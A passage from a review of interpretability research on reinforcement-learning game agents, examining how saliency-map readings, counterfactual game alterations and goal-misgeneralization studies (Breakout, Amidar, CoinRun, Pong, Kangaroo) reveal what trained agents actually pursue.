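| Enduro: it recognises dawn by the colours of the sky and mountains, and gets ready for the next race | It gets ready just as early when an experimenter changes the colours |
| Space Invaders: it has "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and dodges any bullet that crosses one | It stays put when an experimenter moves a bullet across the line |
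| Seaquest: it has "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy | Unclear, though it should at least fire at divers more often than at empty water |
| Breakout: its value estimates depend on the score display | The estimates stay the same when an experimenter changes the displayed score |

Atrey and colleagues single out the claim about the diver as impossible to refute, because it is unclear what would show that the agent had not misunderstood. Zahavy and colleagues, who made the claim, had other evidence of a problem: the agent's value estimate didn't rise when a diver was within reach, and the agent never collected more than two divers. But this fits an agent that has found no use for divers, not necessarily one that takes them for enemies. In Seaquest, divers earn points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface, so an agent could easily fail to learn what they are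 for.

Zahavy and colleagues also made the claim about the score display. They noted that the best Breakout agents of the time scored about 450 of a possible 896 points, or roughly one wall of bricks. The screen looks the same for the second wall as for the first, except for the score, which their saliency maps highlighted. They therefore thought the network relied on those pixels and might not recognise the second wall as the same task. They suggested training an agent with the score hidden but didn't report doing so.

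Another possible explanation is that their agent had little practice on the second wall, since in their own results it often got stuck with a few bricks left while the ball bounced round in a fixed pattern. Several of the agents that Nikulin and colleagues later trained averaged more than 600 points, although nothing in their set-up hid the score. So seeing the score doesn't necessarily stop an agent from getting past the first wall, though it may have stopped the earlier ones.

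Atrey and colleagues think that researchers' expectations strongly influence their interpretations of saliency maps. People understand a game by sorting what they see into kinds of object and working out how the objects affect one another. When they look at a saliency map, they assume that a bright area represents an object they recognise and that several bright areas together represent a tactic. The participants who expected Pac-Man to turn towards the cherry seem to have reasoned similarly, but researchers, unlike the participants, could have tested their assumptions by altering the game.

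### An extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man

Annasamy and Sycara describe two of the three checks in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018). They designed a network that stores 20 reference points for each move, and each point has a fixed value. The network calculates a move's Q-value by comparing the current situation with these points, and another part of the network can turn each point into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for high Q-values contained yellow blobs, in different places for different moves. The researchers suspected that the blobs were Pac-Man and that the agent had memorised which move to make in each place.

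To test this, they added a pellet right next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and made the same moves as before. It was a high-scoring player, averaging about 6,100 points in training, compared with about 2,250 for a more standard agent after the same number of frames. A viewer would have had good reason to say that it was trying to eat the pellets, and would have expected it to eat this one.

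The other test used Space Invaders, where the agent tended to shoot from the far left. This worked well against the triangle of alien ships it faced in training. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same approach and failed to clear the ships.

These tests are more convincing than the pictures that prompted them. When the researchers used the pictures to predict the agent's moves in Ms. Pac-Man, they were right at most 31 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They write that accuracy of 80 to 90 percent would have suggested that the agent was memorising arrangements of objects. But they made the altered scenes by hand and don't say how many they tried or how often the agent coped. They also suspect that the network hardly registered the extra pellet. If so, the test shows that the agent could overlook a pellet, but not how it would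 respond to a new one it noticed.

The result still casts doubt on an earlier interpretation. Zahavy and colleagues had found that their Pac-Man agent collected the four bonus items in the corners of the maze in a fixed order and at very specific times, and concluded that its policy focused on collecting these items while avoiding the ghosts. But an agent that had memorised a profitable route would produce the same timings. Moving one of the bonus items would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

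### Running out of oxygen in Seaquest

The third check concerned oxygen in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a network to generate game frames, then searched for frames in which the agent gave a particular move a high Q-value. They expected low oxygen to appear when the move was "up", but it appeared for all the other moves as well, and they concluded that the agent had not understood the importance of surfacing. They then ran the agent several times and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from hitting enemies.

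Atrey and colleagues seem to describe this check as gathering more saliency samples from further runs, which understates its value. Finding out what killed the agent gives direct evidence about its behaviour, even though Rupprecht and colleagues give no counts. The original reading also came from generated frames, and the suspicion about memorising came mainly from reconstructed pictures. So, strictly speaking, none of the three checks tested a conclusion that researchers had drawn mainly from a saliency map.

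The deaths confirm that the agent failed to surface in time, but it may have stayed down because a submarine that surfaces without a diver on board also loses a life, as Zahavy and colleagues explain. "Up" is not always the sensible move when oxygen is low, although Rupprecht and colleagues assume it is. An agent that had learned this rule but was bad at collecting divers could also suffocate repeatedly. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could place the submarine just below the surface with a diver and very little oxygen, and see whether it went up.

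Other researchers drew conclusions about oxygen from maps alone. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, studied an agent that had not learned to surface. Their map showed no strong activity on the oxygen bar, and they suggested that the agent might never have connected the emptying bar with the end of the game. In one of Nikulin and colleagues' agents, however, the map lit up around the bar as it ran low, and the submarine rose to refill. These were different agents, so both readings could be right. Neither team reports changing the bar on the screen while leaving the real oxygen supply alone, which would have shown whether the agent was using the bar.

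Rupprecht and colleagues ran a better test outside Atari, with an agent trained to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They generated scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger to pedestrians, so they tested it in a version of the simulator where people walked into the road while looking at their phones, and it ran them over. The absence of endangered pedestrians from the generated scenes was weak evidence on its own, because the generator had learned from scenes in which people kept out of the way and may not have been able to draw a near miss. But it led the researchers to a prediction they could test, which would have been wrong if the agent had braked.

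## Three conclusions tested by altering the state of Breakout and Amidar

Rupprecht and colleagues could check their suspicion about pedestrians directly by changing the driving simulator. To check Atari agents in a similar way, Atrey and colleagues turned three interpretations of saliency maps into predictions, then changed the games to see whether the predictions held. One was the popular claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. They formed the other two themselves while watching Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points for walking along each line of a grid while avoiding five enemies.

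### Turning a reading into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers put every claim based on a saliency map into the same form:

concept X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

In this form, the Breakout claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and, as a result, steers the ball towards it. Researchers using this form must name a behaviour they can look for, and the claim about the "celebrating" Enduro agent included none.

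The tests also assume that if the network has learned to identify tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it appears. Atrey and colleagues reason that training is over, so what the network has learned no longer changes. They therefore moved things in the game and checked whether the bright areas on the map moved too.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring the ball to make a saliency map changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game. The network receives a picture that the game could never have drawn, so its output may mean little. If an experimenter instead moves the ball by changing the game's state, the game draws a normal picture with the ball in its new place, and play can continue from there.

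Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game state and the concept under test | Teleporting the player |

In research on causation, an intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes more than the experimenter intended. The same change can be semantics-preserving for one claim and fat-handed for another. Sliding the wall in Breakout sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, which matters if the agent responds only to tunnels it can easily reach.

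The ordinary Atari emulator makes such changes difficult, so the same research group wrote Toybox, which has its own versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game, export its state as text, edit it and let the agent play on. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) checked whether the new versions were close enough to the originals by training ten agents with each of three algorithms on both. The agents reached similar scores in Breakout and Amidar, but the Space Invaders scores weren't comparable because Toybox has only that game's first level.

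### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues began with a frame in which a tunnel was bright on a map made with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. They mirrored the wall of bricks, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too. The tunnel did not light up as it had before in either version. When they slid the wall in small steps, the tunnel became brighter as the wall moved right and dimmer as it moved left. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear.

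They concluded that the brightness depended on location, not simply on whether there was a tunnel. They support this with example frames but no measurements, so it is unclear how large or consistent the effect was.

The result counts against the broad claim that this agent recognises tunnels in general, but not against narrower claims, such as that it learned to aim only at tunnels on the left. Atrey and colleagues also report only where the map was bright in the altered frames, not where the agent then sent the ball. An agent might aim at the moved tunnel even if the map was dim there, or ignore it even if the map was bright.

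Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, had already tested the aim itself. They used two agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, nearly the 432 points for a full wall. The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 out of 864. For each brick, the researchers removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel blocked only by that brick. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes to hit it, and repeated this 30 times per brick.

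An agent that sought tunnels should have finished them quickly anywhere on the board. Instead, the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. Whatever the board looked like, the less trained agent tended to send the ball to the right side and the more trained agent to the centre column. Foley and colleagues concluded that their agents were "only good at making one specific tunnel".

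This is much better evidence than the moved bright spot, although a slow agent may be trying to hit the brick and lack the skill. In a separate test with a single brick left on the board, the median times varied just as widely, so these agents were poor at aiming in general. Timing the same brick with the rest of its column in place would have helped. If the agent hit the centre column equally soon with or without a tunnel there, that would show that the tunnel made no difference. The two agents' different preferences also show the risk of drawing conclusions from a single agent, as Atrey and colleagues seem to have done for each game.

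The agents did more than replay memorised moves, however. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, many of them probably new to the agents, and the agents usually coped. They failed completely only on horizontal launches, where the ball bounces from side to side forever and no player could score.

When the ball was launched almost vertically, the better agent sometimes kept it in play by bouncing it straight up and down in the middle of the board, without breaking any bricks. One explanation Foley and colleagues consider for the agents' trouble with the last brick is that the agents had only learned to survive. Most viewers would say that a Breakout agent is trying to break bricks, but in ordinary play that goal is hard to tell apart from survival, because a ball that stays in play usually breaks bricks.

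### Falsifying the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might be using the score to guide its route. Amidar always plays out the same way if the player makes the same moves, so an agent that repeats its route will see the same score at the same point each time and can use it to identify the next move.

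They changed the displayed score in four ways while the agent played:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it fall at every step.

They ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps. The agent collected a different amount of reward in every version than in the ordinary game, usually because it died early. It did worst with the resets and the random numbers. Yet the score display stayed about as bright as before in all four versions, so the map could not show which changes would harm the agent's play.

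To measure this, the researchers correlated the change in reward with the change in salience between each altered run and the original. According to the paper's main text, only one of the four correlations for object saliency maps was significant. In the appendix, however, three are significant (p < 0.001): 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random numbers and 0.119 for the falling score. The correlation for the frozen score, 0.041, is not significant (p = 0.20).

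This error hardly weakens the argument, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. The p-values are also too low, since they were calculated as if about 1,000 successive moments were independent. And when an agent died, the researchers set its salience to zero and carried its last reward forward, which could create some correlation by itself. So salience and reward were weakly related at most, but the figures don't show that they were unrelated.

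The test also partly supports the map. A bright score display on the map suggests that the network's output depends on the score, and the agent did play worse when the score was wrong. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score. The agent might have been following it as a guide, or the unfamiliar numbers might merely have disrupted its play. A researcher could test these explanations by showing the agent a score from a later part of its usual route. If it used the score as a guide, it should make the moves that belong to that part, rather than the other mistakes expected from mere confusion.

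### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. To check, the researchers first measured each enemy's salience and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured again.

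The table shows the correlations between distance and salience. A negative number means that the enemy was brighter when it was closer, and an asterisk marks a significant result (p < 0.05):

| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
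| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 must be a misprint, since its p-value of 0.35 is far too high for a correlation of that size in 1,000 frames. A correlation of −0.030 would fit the p-value.

The researchers write that in ordinary play there was clearly no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience. That is roughly true of the object maps, except for enemy 4. But on the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, so a viewer who noticed this had seen a real but weak pattern.

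The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Only enemy 1 still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker than before. Judging by the printed figures, there were about 400 measurements for enemy 1 and about 100 for most of the others. The smaller samples could miss a weak effect, but they would probably have shown correlations as strong as those in ordinary play. Something else probably produced the pattern, perhaps the stage of the route at which each enemy usually came near.

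Atrey and colleagues used this case to argue that ordinary observation can sometimes expose a false claim without any experiment. But their blur maps suggest that observation alone would have confirmed the claim about nearby enemies, and that it took an experiment to cast doubt on it.

They also tried a third kind of map, which measures how much tiny changes in each pixel affect the network's output. In ordinary play, these maps gave correlations between −0.055 and −0.145. For the tests with moved enemies, the appendix lists zero for every slope, correlation and p-value. A correlation of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so these entries don't support any conclusion.

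Even accurate figures would leave room for doubt, because distance is a crude measure of danger. The researchers added the horizontal and vertical distances between enemy and player, so an enemy on a neighbouring line with no nearby crossing counts as close, though it may be no threat. If an agent attended only to dangerous enemies, its attention could therefore correlate only weakly with distance.

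### Whether the agent avoids enemies at all

Atrey and colleagues did not check whether the agent moved away from the enemies they had placed near it. This would have been difficult because enemies in the original game seem to follow a stored list of positions. An enemy that an experimenter has moved therefore jumps back to its route at the next step, which leaves enough time to draw a saliency map but not to see whether the agent dodges.

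Tosch and colleagues worked around this by giving the enemies new movement rules. In one version the enemies bounced diagonally across the board, in another they turned at random at every junction, and in a third they chased the player on sight. Each version began with the enemies either in their usual places or all close to the player.

The agent did surprisingly well when the enemies started close by, but the researchers noticed that it was using up its jumps at the beginning of the game. Jumps let it pass enemies safely, and without them it died quickly under all three new rules. The researchers concluded that such agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. The quick deaths can't all be explained by chasing enemies being harder for anyone to escape, because the agent also died quickly when the enemies moved at random.

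A simpler test is to remove enemies, since an agent that tries to avoid them should do better with fewer of them. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that their Amidar agent did significantly worse on average when they removed one enemy, and worse still as they removed more. They think the agent was using the enemies as a signal for what to do next, much as it may have used the score.

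Changing the board can have a similar effect. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started an agent in its usual position but with one line of the grid already filled in. This put the agent closer to completing the board, yet it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. They call such a position unreachable because no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to it. They argue that an agent with a general understanding of the game should still cope, since the rules and the look of the game stay the same.

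These results make it hard to believe that the agents had a general skill of avoiding enemies or filling lines. They are weaker evidence of what the agents were pursuing, because an agent that pursued filled lines but could not make sense of an unfamiliar board would also fail. To identify a goal, researchers need an altered game that the agent still plays competently, so they can see what it pursues. The Breakout agents came closer to meeting this condition, since they kept returning the ball and sent it to the column they usually targeted.

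Tosch and colleagues tried one such test in Space Invaders, where the player can shelter under three shields. When they removed two or all three of the shields, the agent still spent its time in the same places. A viewer who saw it under a shield and concluded it was hiding would probably have been wrong. But in their version of the game even random moves scored fairly well, so the agent may have had little reason to learn to hide.

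### A faulty map or a faulty reading

When a prediction based on a saliency map fails, the map may have misrepresented the network, or the viewer may have misread an accurate map. Huber and colleagues point out that Atrey and colleagues' tests can't show which happened. Huber and colleagues' own test with randomised weights suggests that maps made with the blurring formula could sometimes misrepresent the network, though perhaps less so for the agents Atrey and colleagues used, which estimate value separately.

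Huber and colleagues also tested whether the brightest pixels on the map mattered most to the agent. They hid the whole frame, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest, and recorded the agent's output after each step. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly. They repeated this for 1,000 frames from each of four games and compared the maps with random ones.

The results depended heavily on how they hid the pixels. These are the average scores in Pac-Man for maps made by covering small patches of the screen, when the test measured the Q-value of the chosen move:

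| Map | Frame hidden with black | Frame hidden with random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of map did very well in one test and worse than a random map in the other. A bright area therefore shows that the agent reacts to a particular way of hiding it, which is less than most viewers would assume. This fits the argument for changing the game state, because moving an enemy or tunnel doesn't require choosing a patch colour.

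The benchmark also suggests another reason why the score was bright in Amidar. Huber and colleagues found that every method they tested except SARFA regularly highlighted the score, which they note is a good indicator of how much a situation is worth. The agent may use the score to estimate future reward, as well as or instead of using it to choose a route.

Whether the saliency map or the reading of it was wrong, the resulting belief about the agent is wrong. The main recommendation of Atrey and colleagues, to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and not to confirm them, holds in both cases. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calls saliency maps a primarily exploratory tool, and proposes to measure systematically how an agent's attention changes during training. Measurement makes the maps less open to subjective reading, but it can't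 show by itself that attention to an object explains what the agent does.

Maier and colleagues write that Atrey and colleagues showed that popular explanations of Atari agents are often unfalsifiable and unable to hold up. The first point fits the survey of 46 claims, but three tests on two games are not enough to support the second, especially since only the tunnel claim was popular and the testers came up with the other two themselves.

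Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a system whose workings researchers already know. They take the idea from Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor closely related to the one in the Atari console. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the console in software that reproduces 64 games exactly and lets researchers trace how each part of the machine affects the picture. They can therefore check a saliency map of the console against how the console actually works. They cannot do the same for an agent that plays on the console, because its network is as hard to understand as before.

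### What viewers made of the Amidar agent

Druce and colleagues knew that their agent was fragile, but it did not look that way because it seemed to hide until enemies had passed or to dodge onto a nearby level. They warn that an observer could end up "hallucinating that the agent has learned complex strategic tactics".

They therefore built a display to show people how far to rely on the agent. A graph compared the agent's estimate of future reward with what it went on to collect, and showed how far the current situation was from anything in its training. Text beside the graph explained it. As people watched, the display also showed the results of counterfactual tests, which made small changes to the game, such as adding a line or moving the player. A green border meant the agent would still earn more than 75 percent of its usual reward, and a red border meant it would earn less.

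Eighteen people took part, some with the display and some with only the video. They watched three agents in 12 clips, answered questionnaires, and then predicted from 36 still frames how well each agent would do. The people with the display made only slightly better predictions. The researchers call this result inconclusive, so there is no good evidence that the display improved participants' mental models.

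The display significantly increased acceptance but not trust, although the paper's summary reports a significant increase in both. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with the display and 2.6 without it (p = 0.058). That p-value appears to come from a test only for an increase, and a test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.12. Acceptance was 4.02 with the display and 2.67 without it (p = 0.03). But the acceptance questions were about whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform in different conditions, and people who saw only a video had little reason to agree that it did.

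It is also doubtful whether more trust would have been a success. The researchers built the display to reveal that these agents could do much worse after a small change to the game, so a viewer who understood the display well might have trusted the agents less.

Druce, Jensen and three co-authors looked back on this work in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Jensen had also worked on Toybox and the saliency tests. Their research was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They compare the Amidar agent to an actor following a script. The agent appeared to respond to the enemies around it, but its score collapsed when the researchers made small changes to the scene.

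They also describe people who watched a StarCraft II agent, formed badly mistaken ideas of how it worked and were slow to give them up. Explanations improved these people's mental models, whereas the display in the Amidar study had no clear effect on predictions. The two studies used different games, agents and explanations, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

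## Agents whose goal came to light only when the game was changed

The agents in the altered Amidar games mostly played too badly to show what they were pursuing. Langosco and colleagues set out to produce agents that would still play skilfully after the game was changed but pursue an unexpected goal. Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to collect a coin.

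### The coin at the end of the level

The agent starts at the left of each level. Collecting the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not just memorise its moves. In every one of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Anyone watching would have said the agent was after the coin.

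The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and measured how often the agent got the moved coin. The agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, which often got the coin because it lay on the way. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. If the trained agent instead sometimes sought the coin, always got it when it did, and otherwise did as well as the baseline, it would have been seeking the coin in only about 8 percent of levels.

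The agents could learn to seek the coin if its position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

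### What researchers had seen inside a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined the network of a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. The network produced the probabilities of the agent's moves and an estimate of its chance of getting the coin. The researchers broke the activity in one middle layer down into a few features and checked which images activated each feature most. One feature responded to coins, and others to saws, enemies or long walls.

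They then worked out how much each part of the layer contributed to the value estimate:

contribution of part i = a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂V(αa)/∂a_i dα

Here a is the layer's activity, a_i is the activity of one part, and V is the value estimate. The integral averages the estimate's sensitivity to that part as the whole layer's activity rises from zero (α = 0) to its actual level (α = 1). The contributions add up to the total change in the estimate, which is 0.05 if the estimate is 0.90 with no activity in the layer and 0.95 with the actual activity.

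Coins usually raised the network's estimate and enemies lowered it. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. A reader could naturally conclude from this that the agent recognised coins and was trying to reach them.

The evidence supports only the first half of that conclusion. Langosco's team later ran the same published agent in levels where the coin had been moved, and the agent ignored the coin unless it ran into it by chance. These levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, so they were unfamiliar in other ways too, but the agent could still navigate them.

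Hilton and colleagues had described the main difficulty themselves. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the estimate in ordinary levels would be the same. The method had therefore found both candidates for the agent's goal but had not shown which one the agent was heading for. A feature can also contribute to the value estimate without affecting the agent's moves, because the network produces the two separately.

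Hilton and colleagues did test some of their other interpretations. When they edited the network to remove the saw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. They could have removed the coin feature in the same way. That should have made it harder for the agent to finish levels if it steered by the coin, but not if it simply ran right. The test could still have missed a reliance on coins if the agent had other ways of detecting them. It clearly had other ways of detecting saws, because making them invisible in the game raised the losses to 32.20 percent.

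Testing the agent on new levels would not have exposed the problem either. The agents that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99 percent of levels they had never seen. Those levels had new layouts, but the coin was still at the end.

### Running right or reaching the wall

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what their agent was pursuing instead of the coin. They compared its value estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Both results suggested the agent was trying to reach the wall.

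The researchers tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Its value estimate was highest just before the wall, so the network's value estimates and its choice of actions seemed to reflect different goals.

| Possible goal | Expected if the coin moves | Expected if the wall is passable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
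| Reach the end wall | Runs to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |
| *What the agent did* | *Usually ran to the end* | *Ran through the wall* |

Of the goals in the table, only "get as far right as possible" fits both results. But the agent always started on the left, so "get away from the start" fits them just as well. Starting the agent at the right-hand end of a level could distinguish between these two goals. The agent might also have had no destination, only a tendency to press "right" whenever nothing was in the way. A level where the agent had to make a long detour to the left before it could go farther right would test that.

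Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals may explain the behaviour. One altered game that the agent played skilfully was enough to show that it was not pursuing the coin. Identifying what it was pursuing is harder, because each new test can only rule out some of the remaining goals.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell whether an agent that fails in an altered game is pursuing the wrong goal or is simply lost. They compare two kinds of explanation for the path τ that the agent took. One is that it was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following some fixed set of rules d without a goal:

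p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The sums run over all the reward functions and sets of rules under consideration. If the agent earns little reward in the altered game but p_agent is on average larger than p_device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization under the paper's definition.

The researchers tried this on a grid with paths they had constructed themselves. Some paths led efficiently to where the target used to be. For these, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is smaller for better explanations, was 14.1 for the goal-directed explanation and 30 for the fixed rules. Other paths wandered at random until they joined a memorised route. For these, the values were 72 and 69, slightly in favour of fixed rules. The method therefore separated the two kinds of failure, but only in a very simple case. The researchers say that the calculation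 quickly becomes impossible in larger games and that sensible priors are hard to choose.

The same framework gives each goal a probability, using the rule that Baker and colleagues used to describe how people infer goals. The agent's path can be evidence for "get as far right as possible" over "get away from the start" only in a game where the two goals would lead to different paths.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how hard it can be to say what an agent's goal is. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This suggests that the agent relied more on colour than on shape, but it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in training indicated which should count.

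In the second game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. This fits the researchers' description better than "collect every key, then open the remaining chests", which would explain much of the agent's other behaviour.

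### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues were building agents whose decisions people could follow when they discovered the Pong shortcut, in which an agent watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). These agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during random play.

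They suspected that ordinary neural-network agents used the same shortcut, so they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. That could have been partly because the screen looked unfamiliar. A second altered game avoids most of this problem by showing the opponent but freezing it after it returns the ball. The ball is in full view, and only the opponent's position has stopped being a useful guide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* gives results for six training methods, on a scale from −21 to 21:

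| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily, although the opponent had become no harder to beat.

Saliency maps had not exposed the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues made maps for PPO and DQN agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Unlike the hint pixels in the Breakout study, a highlighted paddle did not look suspicious. The maps also could not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. The ball may have been highlighted because the agent used it for something else, such as timing.

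Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but the agent may have had the right goal and a bad way of pursuing it. An agent whose goal was to return the ball, but which judged the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, would line up with the frozen paddle and miss. So would an agent whose goal was to stay level with the opponent. We cannot distinguish these two agents from the scores, and we could not do so from a recording of where the agent's paddle went.

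When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects their own agents could use, the resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. This shows that the ball gives enough information to play well, but it doesn't show what the earlier agents were pursuing.

### Easier games and lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends this approach to many other Atari games. The paper argues that failure on a harder version of a game proves little, because even a competent agent might fail just from the added difficulty. It therefore uses changes meant to make a game easier for people, or at least no harder.

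People recruited online (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number) were each assigned to one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the ordinary game for 15 minutes and the altered one for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the altered games, in most of them by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in a Ms. Pac-Man game with a new maze. Most agents did far worse in the altered games. Even agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust training method for ordinary neural-network agents, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15.

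The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and agents, because the researchers deliberately chose changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle. People also played the altered game last, when they had the most practice.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and a viewer would probably say that the agent is trying to get across without being hit. Stopping all the cars should make this trivial, but the DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 agents then went from about 30 crossings to none or almost none. Only the IMPALA agent still crossed as often as before.

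A viewer who had predicted that these agents would cross an empty-looking road would have been badly wrong. But the low scores don't show what the agents were pursuing, because they may have been trying to cross and relied on moving cars as their cue to go. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. The most likely explanation is that the agent could no longer recognise them, not that it had never been trying to return the ball.

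The manual for Kangaroo describes a mother kangaroo trying to rescue her child from monkeys on the top floor. But Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. A viewer who says that such an agent is trying to rescue the child is wrong about both its trained goal and its pursued goal. When researchers removed the monkeys and their coconuts, leaving a safe route to the child, the scores of all six agents fell from several thousand points to fewer than 100.

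With the monkeys gone, an agent whose goal was to punch them would have had nothing left to do. The reward function explains why the agents preferred punching when there were monkeys, but not why they failed to collect the fruit or reach the child without them, since both still earned points. The agents may have learned to pursue only one source of reward, or may not have learned how to play without monkeys.

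### Forecasting where a mouse would go

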